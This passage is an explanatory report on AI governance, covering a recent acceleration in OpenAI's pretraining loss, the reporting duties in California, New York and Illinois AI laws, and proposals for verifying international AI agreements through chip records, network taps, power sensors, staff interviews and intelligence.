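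Recent evidence from OpenAI concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI systems, analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

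The loss figures alone do not show how much is due to greater efficiency and how much to greater computing power. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks efficiency is a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and had spare computing power to use. If so, the recent rate may not last. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

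Whatever the cause, outsiders could measure the acceleration only because OpenAI released its figures. Satellite images of its data centres would not have shown how well its models predicted text.

### What AI developers have to report

Under Article 7, governments report tonnes of controlled substances, which the secretariat can compare with a limit. The new American state laws mostly require documents and incident reports from AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and requires summaries of risk assessments for models that developers use internally, so it covers some systems that outsiders cannot test.

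New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade news site The Paypers, reports that the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It also reports that fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue.

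These deadlines are much shorter than the Montreal Protocol's, but a developer first has to notice an incident and recognise that it is serious enough to report. A regulator also has less to check the reports against, because there is no equivalent of a trading partner's import figures and an AI incident inside a company may leave no record outside it.

Independent audits could fill part of this gap. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. As in the Multilateral Fund's factory audits, an auditor could compare a developer's account of a training run with other records, such as computer logs and cloud bills. But auditors would visit only declared companies and would be unlikely to find an undeclared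 one.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the chief executives of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Foreign developers that did not sign have made no such commitment.

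### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early and influential proposal, suggested that AI chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would re-run parts of it to check whether the recorded training could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large stock of unmonitored chips.

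*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a broader plan, based on published research and 18 expert interviews. It considers rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that declared work was as described, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody had a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. The plan has six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

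| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters and similar devices help check the total amount of computing | Needs separate, trusted computers for the analysis |
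| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence from people, computers and communications | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The sensor-based layer is the closest to atmospheric monitoring. Suppose inspectors estimate from power readings that a data centre did 100 units of computing in a month, but its declared work adds up to only 80. They would ask about the other 20. As with leakage from old foam, the size of the gap depends on an assumption, in this case about how efficiently the chips ran. If the chips did only 80 per cent as much work per unit of electricity as the inspectors assumed, there would be no undeclared work.

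Two proposals from late 2026 would limit what companies achieve instead of how many chips they use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. He suggests that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures.

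A limit on loss, unlike a limit on chips, would continue to apply as training became more efficient. It would also give regulators a number to track from year to year, as the Ozone Secretariat does with tonnes. But loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, so Mowshowitz warns that results from different companies are hard to compare. OpenAI used private text from its own code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

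Loss also leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and follow instructions. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was much more capable. A regulator relying on loss alone would have missed most of that progress.

### How far verification could go

Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical obstacle they identified, and conclude that states could eventually become confident in verification. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. However, the researchers expect that determined states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until the technology improves substantially. Engineers have yet to build or properly test many of these devices, whereas NOAA and AGAGE have been measuring CFC-11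 for almost five decades.

Sceptics doubt how much outsiders can learn from a distance. In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number, type or power use of chips. The Federation of American Scientists study acknowledges that satellite images do not show chips, but argues that they can independently confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The Horinger estimate supports both positions, since its power figure started from visible cooling equipment, while its chip figures came from sales data. Heim later worked on the six-layer plan, which uses satellite images only as a supplement.

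The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Outsiders can already tell that one country's largest site has many times the computing capacity of another's, but inspectors would need access to chips, records or staff to verify a rule about a particular model. The value of any limit on large data centres also depends on whether leading models continue to need them, and the estimates of falling requirements put that in doubt.

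A country would have to let inspectors install network taps and sensors in its data centres and question its staff, a political problem that the station at Gosan largely avoids. Baker and colleagues warn that such checks could expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and they propose safeguards against both. They also note that other states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Of the six layers, national intelligence would be the easiest to use without another country's consent, but a country might be unwilling to share the evidence it needed to convince others.
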